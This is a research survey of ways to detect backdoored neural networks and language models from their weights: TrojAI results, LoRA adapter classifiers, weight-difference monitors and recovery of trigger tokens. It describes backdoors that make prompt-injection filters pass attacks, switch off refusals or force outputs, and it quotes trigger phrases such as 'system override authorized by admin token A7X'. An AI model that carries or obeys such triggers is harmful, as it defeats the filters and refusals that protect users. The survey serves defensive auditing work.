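*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* extracts circuits by pruning. It searches for the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels and similar units) that can still do a task, and fixes the remaining nodes at their average values. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the full models were doing.

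Drori's first check used a nonsense task. In the real task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". For the nonsense task, Drori changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy. The nonsense task was harder, since the real one took about 10 nodes, but pruning can evidently assemble a circuit for a task the model was never trained to do.

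Parts of the real circuits also behaved differently from the same parts in the full model. In the pronoun task, the full model has a head that attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit kept none of that head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept were active almost only on names. In another circuit, one node distinguished questions from statements but did not do so in the full model.

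Drori's most serious result for an auditor is that pruning can produce a circuit that follows a different rule from the full model. The task was to choose the pronoun in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the right pronoun matches the first name. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, where the second rule gives the wrong answer, so it could not have been relying on that rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a good score. Many of those 77 circuits followed the second rule and failed on same-gender sentences. An auditor who had only one of these circuits would predict errors that the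 full model mostly doesn't make.

Normalisation also contributed to the problem here. Pruned circuits produced smaller vectors, which the model then scaled up, so a few nodes could have an outsized effect. Holding the scaling at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. It improved one model's circuits on same-gender sentences but made another's worse.

Drori replaced missing nodes with zeros, unlike the original method, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The results are therefore weaker evidence against the published circuits than against pruning for size and accuracy alone. Drori says that using averages might have been more faithful but would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. Drori also considers the findings evidence against the pruning method, and only weak evidence about sparse training.

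One commenter, whose wording suggests involvement in the original work, was surprised by the result with zeros and wrote that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". The commenter praised the evidence that nodes behaved differently after pruning and did not dispute the main conclusion.

Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar problems in that work. In a large network, a search can ablate important nodes whose effects happen to cancel out, leaving a tiny circuit that still gives the right answer. The commenter proposes the adversarial test used in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The commenter's group makes the adversary choose one set of parts for a whole batch of inputs, to keep it from exploiting random noise.

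Learned replacements for a model's layers can also match the model's outputs while computing them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a tool that replaces MLP layers with simpler features that can each write to several later layers. In a toy model with a known circuit, the tool matched the model's behaviour but turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. An auditor reading the tool's circuit would not see the intermediate steps, even if one of them checked for a backdoor trigger.

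## Competitions and classifiers trained on many labelled models

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor may be able to use a classifier trained on other models instead of finding the model's circuits. Researchers train many networks, some clean and some with backdoors, and calculate features of each network's weights, such as the size of every matrix. They fit a classifier to predict from these features whether a network has a backdoor, then test it on networks not used in the fitting. Han and colleagues describe the general idea as treating trained weights as a new kind of data.

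Using the finished classifier is static inspection, but building it requires dozens or hundreds of other models whose history the researchers know. Its results are reliable only for suspect models that resemble those.

### The TrojAI competitions

The largest test of this design was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA announced it in February 2019 and started work in 2020. According to the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from suppliers and cannot see the training data.

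NIST, the US standards institute, built the models and ran the tests. In each round, research teams received a set of labelled models to learn from and submitted their detectors in software containers. NIST ran the detectors on hidden models in virtual machines with no network connection. The teams never received the hidden models, so they could not inspect them by hand or adjust a detector to fit them.

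NIST built 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with backdoors. They included 6,882 models for language tasks such as judging sentiment, 6,790 image classifiers, 2,568 models for cybersecurity, 1,912 game-playing and control agents, 918 object detectors and 194 large language models. The smallest had a few simple layers and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

A fair test was hard to make because a badly trained network can look like a backdoored one. If a small patch on an image changes the classifier's answer, the cause may be a backdoor or an ordinary weakness. NIST therefore trained the models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. Even so, false positives remained a major problem throughout the programme.

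The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and later by AUC. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Always giving a 50% probability of a backdoor results in a cross-entropy of 0.69 and an AUC of 0.5. One TrojAI detector had an AUC of 0.72 and a cross-entropy of 0.97, so it ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities scored worse than a constant 50%.

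### From weight statistics to a linear classifier

That detector came from a team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). It calculates simple statistics for each layer, or for each channel within a layer, including the smallest and largest weights, the mean, the spread, several measures of overall size, and the singular values. A standard machine-learning method, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined), then separates clean models from poisoned ones. In most rounds this took between 9 and 50 minutes for all the models together.

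It is hard to predict which weight statistics will help detect poisoned networks. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average weight sizes of clean and poisoned TrojAI image classifiers from 2022 overlapped so much that they predicted poisoning no better than chance. One might have expected the poisoned networks to have larger weights, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest that used the size of each matrix separately was right 64% of the time, but nobody could say why.

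Huster and colleagues then used the weights themselves instead of the statistics. Their classifier needs several models with the same architecture. When all of them come from one pretrained model, it works as follows.

1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from each model's weights, matrix by matrix.
2. Divide each resulting matrix by the standard deviation of its entries.
3. Fit a trial classifier to each matrix alone, and keep the 25 matrices that do best on held-out models.
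4. For each remaining weight, calculate the AUC it would have as a detector by itself. Keep the 1,000 weights with the largest |AUC − 0.5|, since a weight that is reliably lower in poisoned models is as useful as one that is reliably higher.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which gives the probability of a backdoor as 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x is the list of 1,000 values and w and b are numbers learned from the labelled models.
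6. Apply the formula to models outside the training set.

By itself, subtracting the reference shifts every model by the same amount and leaves the classes as separable as before. It helps because the division that follows then adjusts for how much fine-tuning changed each matrix. Without the subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in one round of object detectors and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a round of question-answering models.

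The fourth step shows why the hidden models matter. Suppose a network has ten million weights, none of them related to backdoors, and the researchers have 25 clean and 25 poisoned models. By luck alone, the best 1,000 weights would each have an AUC above about 0.8 or below about 0.2 on those 50 models. A classifier built from them would do very well on those models but no better than chance on new ones.

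Models trained from scratch pose another problem, because the order of their neurons is arbitrary. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the entries of each matrix from smallest to largest. If one network has a row of weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and another has the same weights in the order (0.9, 0.2, −0.5), both rows become (−0.5, 0.2, 0.9). Sorting makes the models comparable but discards which neurons connect to which.

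Sorting was tested on four sets of image classifiers from a 2022 competition, all trained from scratch. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87, from 0.71 to 1.00 and from 0.44 to 0.90 on three sets, and left it at 1.00 on the fourth. Sorting worsened results on TrojAI models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, lowering the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture, presumably because the positions were meaningful in those models.

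The table gives AUCs on TrojAI rounds for both methods. The last column shows the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues found on the public leaderboard, and a dash means the works cited here give no score.

| Round | Type of model | ICSI weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
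| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

These are strong results for methods that never run the suspect model. The exception is round 13, in which the hidden models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The linear classifier did no better than guessing in that round, and only one entry scored above 0.8. That entry used a form of trigger inversion, which requires running the model because it searches for an input that sets off the backdoor.

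A classifier can sometimes detect models with a kind of trigger it was not trained on. In a smaller experiment, Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks to recognise items of clothing, using two kinds of trigger. They fitted the classifier to models with one kind and tested it on models with the other. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. These networks were all small and trained in the same way, which probably made the task much easier than round 13.

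### Why large models are harder

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when a reference set is available, but performs significantly worse on large, complex models. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, particularly as models grew, although it takes far more computing power.

They attribute this to the spare capacity of large networks. When a small network needs all its weights for its main task, adding a backdoor requires changes large enough to notice. In a network with many more weights than it needs, the backdoor can consist of thousands of tiny changes, each no bigger than the random variation between training runs.

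Some evidence supports this. The ICSI team's detector became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. In an earlier TrojAI round, the linear classifier did better on the smaller question-answering models, Electra and DistilBERT, than on the larger RoBERTa. But Reese and colleagues warn that other things change with size. Bigger models have more features, so a classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting, and different architectures may hide backdoors differently.

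Poor results on large language models may reflect too few training examples as well as better-hidden backdoors. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training models per architecture, but the two TrojAI rounds on detecting backdoors in large language models supplied only 12 and 11. Large models are expensive to build and store. The 194 that NIST made were 1% of its models but took up a quarter of the disk space.

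### Classifiers for LoRA adapters

Researchers can avoid the shortage by using adapters, because training one takes little compute even when the base model is large. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Some of the backdoors made a model misclassify film reviews or news stories, and others made it produce toxic text.

For every query and value matrix, PEFTGuard multiplies the adapter's two thin matrices to get the full change, then stacks the results. For Llama-2 7B, the stack has 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 1.07 billion in all. A small neural network reduces the stack and labels the adapter clean or backdoored.

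When the training and test adapters came from the same attack, accuracy on Llama-2 7B was at least 98% for every dataset and trigger type tested. It was also above 98% on six other base models, including one with 13 billion parameters. In one setting, about 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy. An older method that feeds chosen queries to the model and classifies its internal responses reached only 51% on the adapters that produced toxic text.

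The classifiers did much worse when tested on a different kind of attack from the one they were fitted to. Sun and colleagues used four kinds of trigger in news stories: a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure, and a rewrite in biblical style. The table gives accuracy and AUC for classifiers fitted to one kind and tested on each.

| Fitted to | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
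|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100%, 1.00 | 50%, 0.67 | 50%, 0.72 | 50%, 0.66 |
| Fixed sentence | 54%, 0.85 | 98%, 1.00 | 54%, 0.89 | 64%, 0.97 |
| Sentence structure | 57%, 0.83 | 61%, 0.85 | 99%, 1.00 | 95%, 0.99 |
| Biblical style | 50%, 0.80 | 50%, 0.72 | 50%, 0.85 | 100%, 1.00 |

A classifier would get 50% accuracy by giving every adapter the same verdict. The AUCs are better than that, so the backdoored adapters still tended to score higher than the clean ones, but the cutoff was in the wrong place. Moving it would require labelled examples of the new attack, which an auditor facing an unknown attacker doesn't have.

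More varied training helped. Sun and colleagues trained a detector on three of the attacks and reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the fourth. They also used a different training objective and averaged several classifiers. All four attacks still involved the same news task and base model. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used just 20 numbers per adapter. They took the weight changes to the query, key, value and output matrices of one layer and calculated five statistics for each:

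- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries
- the share of the largest singular value, σ₁/Σσⱼ
- the entropy of the singular values, −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ/Σσ
- the kurtosis of the entries

The third and fourth statistics, the largest singular value's share of the total and the entropy, measure how far the change concentrates in one direction. Singular values of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give a share of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.84, while four equal values give 0.25 and 1.39. The researchers expected a backdoor to look more like the first case, because it links one trigger to one response.

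They fitted a separate logistic regression for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each then classified 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters without a mistake. But the new poisoned adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as those used for fitting, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The most informative statistic was the largest singular value's share for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, so there was no single backdoor signature that an auditor could use across base models.

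### One statistic at two scales

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested whether one number could be enough. The adapters turned open Qwen 2.5 models into filters for prompt injections, which are inputs containing instructions meant to hijack a model. Poisoned training examples taught some adapters to label an injection as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

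Each adapter changed 196 matrices. Lelle measured the size of each change, adjusted for the dimensions of the matrix, and took the standard deviation of the 196 sizes. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this standard deviation was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones, which gives an AUC of 1.000. The calculation took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.645. Lelle had four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, and the poisoned adapter had the higher number in 49 of the 76 pairs. The backdoors worked at least as well as before and needed fewer poisoned examples.

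Lelle traced the fall to random seeds, the starting numbers that determine an adapter's initial weights and the order of its training examples. In the smaller model, poisoning raised the statistic by an average of 4.6 millionths, while the clean adapters varied by about 1.1 millionths. In the larger model, the average rise was 0.53 millionths, while the clean adapters varied by 2.1. Every adapter trained with one seed scored between 57.3 and 60.0 millionths, however much poison it had, and those trained with another scored between 62.3 and 64.2.

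None of the other 18 statistics that Lelle tried on the larger model had an AUC above 0.70. The best caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a cutoff with no false positives. Four clean adapters are too few to set a cutoff reliably, and adding more could only leave it unchanged or raise it.

This is strong evidence against using a single summary number, but weaker evidence that weight classifiers in general fail at 7 billion parameters. PEFTGuard, which used the full matrices and hundreds of labelled adapters, was almost perfect at that size and at 13 billion. The tasks and backdoors also differed, so the two studies don't show how much of the gap comes from the features and how much from the number of examples.

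Settings other than size can also shift the statistic. Lelle trained adapters of rank 8 and 32 for the smaller Qwen model, and the statistic still separated clean adapters from poisoned ones within each rank. But the cutoff for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can usually read the rank from the adapter's settings file and choose a cutoff to match.

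On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the original statistic did little better than chance (0.556), while the average size of the changes separated the adapters perfectly. That test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. Random scores would rank all three poisoned adapters above the clean ones one time in 20, and Lelle tried several statistics, so the perfect score was quite possibly luck.

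Running the adapters gave results that transferred better between models. Lelle put a few dozen phrases in front of known injections and looked for any that unexpectedly made the adapter label the injections harmless. The cutoff from the smaller Qwen model correctly classified all seven adapters tested on the larger Qwen model and all four on Llama. However, the main measure failed for a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", when none of the test phrases resembled it.

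### Ten bad models among 100,000

According to Lelle, public sites host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. TrojAI's scores don't show how many of a detector's alarms would be false when backdoors are rare, because about half the models in its test sets were poisoned and AUC doesn't depend on that proportion.

Suppose that 10 of 100,000 uploaded models are bad and that a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean models. The number of false alarms is

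99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000.

If the detector also catches all ten bad models, it flags about 1,010 models, about 1% of which are bad. An auditor shouldn't remove a model or accuse its author because of a flag alone. The detector would still be useful for choosing which models to test next, because running 1,010 models takes much less compute than running 100,000.

Catching all ten with so few false alarms would take a better detector than most of those in TrojAI. Suppose the scores of clean and bad models follow bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 then catches half of the bad models at a 1% false-positive rate. Limiting false alarms to about ten would require a rate of 0.01%, at which the same detector would catch about 8% of the bad models, or on average fewer than one of the ten.

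The published tests are too small to establish such low rates. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false positives among 50 clean adapters for each base model. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 5.8% would have none among 50 clean adapters 5% of the time, yet it would produce about 5,800 false positives in 100,000 models. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 clean models with no false positives. NIST built fewer models than that for TrojAI across all 27 datasets.

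The clean models would also have to resemble the models people upload. The 50 clean test adapters came from four standard training sets. Real uploads vary much more in their data, rank and training method, and the LoRA studies show that changing any of these can change a classifier's scores.

### Harmful behaviour or traces of a recipe

In all the backdoor studies, the labels describe how researchers made each model. They label a model "poisoned" if its training data was poisoned, whether or not it behaves badly. A model labelled "clean" may still be unsafe. Reese and colleagues found that networks often learn exploitable shortcuts without any attacker, such as always associating cows with grass, and they call these shortcuts natural trojans.

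Lelle's figures show that an adapter can be labelled as poisoned without having a working backdoor. On the smaller Qwen model, three adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples respectively had no working backdoor. The trigger phrase succeeded on at most 1.7% of injections, the same rate as for a clean adapter. Yet the weight statistic for all three was above the highest clean value, so the detector would flag them. This helps someone tracing suspicious training data, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model is dangerous would count these as false alarms.

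The statistic also pointed to the wrong matrices. In the smaller model, the gate projections, which control how strongly MLP neurons activate, grew most under poisoning. Of the three kinds of MLP matrix, the down projections, which write the MLP's result back to the residual stream, grew least. Lelle tested which matrices the backdoor depended on by activation patching, with values from a clean adapter. Replacing the output of the down projections in four neighbouring layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%. Patching the gate projections reduced it to 10% at best. This experiment compared only one pair of adapters.

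The clearest sign that PEFTGuard responds to the training method came from AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. A classifier fitted to ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA adapters, meaning it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one, even though the backdoor came from the same data in both cases. When Sun and colleagues fitted the classifier to AdaLoRA adapters instead, it was 100% accurate, so the weights did contain a usable difference between clean and backdoored adapters, but in a different form.

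The weights sometimes reveal what a backdoor makes the model do. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues planted backdoors in their Llama adapters that made the model write "HACKED". They projected the strongest direction of the change in one output matrix into the vocabulary and looked for tokens beginning that word among the top 20. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the first such token had an average rank of 4.75. At 1%, the average was 20.35, where 21 means that no such token appeared. An auditor could read the stronger backdoors directly from the weights, but the classifier cannot use this information because its 20 statistics do not include which tokens a direction promotes.

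In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tried to detect a disposition instead of a backdoor. Paul used 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, including ten healthy ones trained on good example answers. Another 14 were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight of these adapters learned to prefer harmful answers and six unhelpful ones. Paul made ten more by converting steering vectors (directions in a model's activations that shift its behaviour) into weight changes, without any training.

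The classifier used the size, shape and direction of each weight change, and direction mattered most. It separated healthy adapters from reversed-preference ones perfectly, and also separated the harmful kind from the unhelpful kind, but the test sets contained only two to five adapters of each kind. On the harder comparison, using the value matrices alone gave an AUC of 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 1.00.

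Paul then ran the 24 healthy and DPO adapters on 330 harmful requests. On average, the healthy adapters complied with 11.2% of the requests, those trained on harmful answers with 26.6%, and those trained on unhelpful answers with 15.3%. The rank correlation between the classifier's score and compliance was 0.72. But nearly all the scores were close to 0 for healthy adapters and close to 1 for both kinds of DPO adapter, so they indicated drift about as strongly in the unhelpful adapters as in the harmful ones. The unhelpful adapters may have changed in how helpful they were, which the test did not measure.

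All the reversed adapters were trained with DPO and all the healthy ones with another method, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising DPO. When Paul applied it to the steering adapters, it rated each of them healthier than every DPO adapter. The steering adapters produced only incoherent text, so this isn't clear evidence that the classifier misses harm, but it shows that a high score depends on the method used to change the weights. Comparing the harmful and unhelpful adapters avoids this problem because both used DPO, although they used different sets of questions. A better test would add DPO adapters trained on ordinary preferences and harmful adapters trained on example answers.

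## Controlled comparisons of a fine-tuned model with its base

An auditor who has the suspect model's base can look for what fine-tuning changed, without the labelled bad models that classifiers need. Subtracting the base's weights from the suspect model's leaves only the changes, which are small compared with the weights themselves. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that an ordinary fine-tune changed the weight matrices of the small language models it studied by about 0.1% of their overall size. Without the base model, the auditor would have to find that change among all the patterns from the original training.

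### Why the difference is easier to read

Let a be the vector that enters a matrix. Fine-tuning changes what the matrix does to it by

W_suspect a − W_base a = ΔW a

where ΔW is the weight difference. Singular value decomposition splits this change into separate steps, ordered by strength:

ΔW a = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

Step i measures how well the input matches the pattern vᵢ, multiplies the result by the singular value σᵢ, and adds that multiple of the direction uᵢ to the output. If fine-tuning trained a layer to respond to a trigger phrase, one would expect a step with a large σᵢ, a vᵢ that matches the phrase, and a uᵢ that pushes the model towards the backdoor's response.

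Training by gradient descent tends to produce differences like this. One training step on one input v changes the matrix by −η g vᵀ, where g is the error signal at the output and η is the learning rate. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that T steps on the same input add up to

ΔW = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) vᵀ

which responds to only one input direction, however large T is. Real fine-tuning uses thousands of different inputs, so the difference is a sum of many such terms. But all the examples that teach a backdoor contain its trigger, so many of their terms should point the same way.

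The wrong measurement can hide this concentration. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counted the singular values of a fine-tuning update that were more than 1% as large as the biggest. The count was 97% of the maximum possible, compared with 99.6% for pure noise (the difference between two random initialisations of the same model), so fine-tuning looked almost random by this measure. But the update's leading direction held 4.2% of its energy (the sum of the squared singular values), 6.6 times the leading direction's share in noise. The other 96% is in other directions, so an auditor who reads only the leading directions could miss a change that is small compared with the rest of the fine-tune.

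Zhong and Raghunathan also tested how much subtracting the base model's weights matters, using five models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback. With directions from the weight difference, their monitor flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in every model, with under 1% false positives. With directions from the fine-tuned model's own weights, it flagged all triggered prompts in two models, 41% in a third, and between 6% and 7% in the other two. The false-positive rate with these directions was about 10%, so in the last two models the monitor was less likely to flag a triggered prompt than an ordinary one.

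### Monitoring activity along the changed directions

The method in *Watch the Weights* has a static step, followed by a step that runs the fine-tuned model. Without passing any text through the model, the static step takes the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one in attention and one in the MLP, and subtracts the base model's version of each. It keeps the 20 leading output directions uᵢ of each difference, which gives 40 per layer. These are the strongest directions of change, but this step doesn't show what any of them means.

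Zhong and Raghunathan run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. At every token, they compute the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each direction, and record each direction's lowest and highest values. If a later input produces a value outside one of these ranges, they flag the input and widen the range to include the new value.

If n ordinary inputs come independently from the same source, the newest has a 1/n chance of producing the highest value along a given direction and a 1/n chance of producing the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false positive is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 conversations.

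The table gives results for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. Some rows are averages over several models.

| How the backdoor was trained | Trigger | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
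| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Discussion of OpenAI | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned feedback | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

On the five models trained on poisoned feedback, a competing method that uses only the model's outputs detected between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-positive rate.

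The weakest result is for the LoRA model with three alternative triggers. Two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", often occur in ordinary conversations, and Zhong and Raghunathan think this widened the normal ranges. When they trained a similar model with three rare words as triggers, the monitor flagged 52.5% of prompts before the reply, up from 27.3%, but only 69.7% by the end of the reply, so common words don't explain most of the shortfall.

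Detection also depends on how cleanly the backdoor was trained. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on poorer data, often wrote incoherent text. When the trigger combined two words, the monitor flagged only 56% of those models' completions. It flagged all such completions from models trained on regenerated data.

These figures measure how well the monitor protects a running system. An auditor deciding whether to release a model has a harder problem, because the monitor raises an alarm only when someone sends the trigger.

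### Unlearned topics and released models

In unlearning, a developer trains a model to lose particular knowledge. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the monitor on three such models and counted how often it flagged questions about the forgotten subject. It flagged 91% of these questions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 95% for one trained to produce nonsense when asked for harmful content, and 36% for Zephyr-RMU, which was trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

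Zephyr-RMU also provided the section's clearest evidence about a dangerous capability. Unlearning had cut its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above guessing. When the researchers suppressed the model's activity along flagged directions, the score rose to 56.2%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Most of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights, although ordinary questions no longer brought it out. On cybersecurity, they recovered 39% of the loss. The same kind of intervention worked less well on the Harry Potter model, which even then credited the books to R. L. Stine. The researchers found the directions by static inspection, but they had to run the model to show that the knowledge was still there.

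Auditors of released models have no list of suspicious topics to start from. Zhong and Raghunathan ran OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same million conversations and collected those with the most extreme values along each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised, in at most ten words, what the conversations for each direction had in common. One summary for Llama begins "Safety refusals to explicit sexual content". This identifies the subject of a change but not whether fine-tuning made the model refuse more or less.

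Some of the summaries matched the models' behaviour. Emojis appeared in 2.3% of Qwen's summaries and in at most 0.2% of the other models', and Qwen used emojis in 25 of 50 replies where they would have been suitable. But the number of directions is a poor guide to how strong a habit is. OLMo had one emoji direction and used emojis in 26% of its replies, while Llama had two and used them in 6%.

OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check whether the directions missed any of its topics. Politics was a topic in 3.7% of a sample of its supervised fine-tuning examples, yet no direction had a political summary. The researchers suggest that including data on a subject may not be enough to change behaviour. A missing direction therefore doesn't show that a subject was absent from training. A backdoor would also not appear unless its trigger was in the million conversations.

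### Finding a trigger without running the suspect

Khilar tried to read the trigger itself from the weights. The test models answer questions about capital cities, and users often suggest an answer in the question. Normally the models give the right capital even if the user suggests a wrong one. When the prompt begins with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored models agree with whatever the user suggests. To make the task harder, Khilar included decoy phrases in the training data, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by correct answers. Khilar also kept the embedding matrix fixed during fine-tuning, so the trigger could leave no trace there.

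The method needs the base model and a few clean fine-tunes of it. It has four steps.

1. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year". For each early layer l, record the vectors that enter the attention and MLP input matrices. The average for token k is x_l[k].
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from the suspect's to get ΔW. For each token, calculate how strongly the difference acts on it.
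3. Compare that number with the numbers the same token gets when one clean fine-tune is subtracted from another.
4. Take each token's highest score across the attention and MLP parts of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Report the top token that contains only letters and has at least three of them.

The number in step 2 is the token's salience:

σ_l(k) = (1/|M_l|) Σ ‖ΔW x_l[k]‖

The sum runs over M_l, the set of input matrices in that part of the layer. For example, if a single ΔW has rows (0.06, 0) and (0.08, 0), it maps the token vector (1, 0) to (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.10. It maps the token vector (0, 1) to zero, so fine-tuning did not change this matrix's output for that token.

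Raw salience mostly reflects the base model. Different fine-tunes of one base tend to amplify the same directions, and the salience scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Step 3 therefore converts each token's salience to a standard score:

z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's salience over all pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models give ten pairs. A standard deviation estimated from so few values can be too small by chance, so Khilar raises the lowest fifth of the deviations to a common minimum.

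Suppose token A has a salience of 0.30 in the suspect model, and its salience across clean fine-tunes has a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Its standard score is (0.30 − 0.28)/0.02 = 1. Token B has a salience of only 0.10, but its clean mean is 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its standard score is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.01 = 6. B ranks first by standard score despite its lower raw salience, because its salience is much further above what is normal for clean fine-tunes.

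Khilar committed to the main procedure in writing before making the triggers for the final tests. The procedure returned one of the trigger's own tokens as its top candidate for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2 medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It also succeeded on all six backdoors in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar does not count these because that model learned the task badly. The GPT-2 result is slightly less independent than the SmolLM2 result because Khilar had already used the GPT-2 triggers in experiments that influenced which layers to scan.

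The standard score was essential. In a comparison on three backdoors, the method recovered all three with it and none when Khilar ranked tokens by raw salience instead. The clean fine-tunes could come from a different task than the suspect model's. In one set of tests, the method recovered all six triggers using clean models trained on unrelated material.

A simpler version of the method tests only whether a model has a backdoor, by checking whether the model's highest standard score exceeds the highest score from clean models. At first, this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every difference to a typical size removed the false alarms, and the method still detected all 50 backdoored models in that test.

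When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the backdoor still succeeded on 97% of triggered prompts, so the weights that revealed the trigger were not what made the backdoor work. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still ranked a trigger token first. The method detects a trace of the training, not the mechanism behind the backdoor. Recovering a trigger therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor works, and restoring the scanned weights doesn't make the model safe.

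The trigger token is still useful. Across six backdoors, deleting the recovered token from prompts cut the backdoors' average success rate from 100% to 5%. In a separate test on 17 models, another round of fine-tuning on clean data left the average rate at 99%. But an auditor can't tell from "ledger" that the hidden behaviour is flattery, and would have to run the model on likely phrases containing the word to find out.

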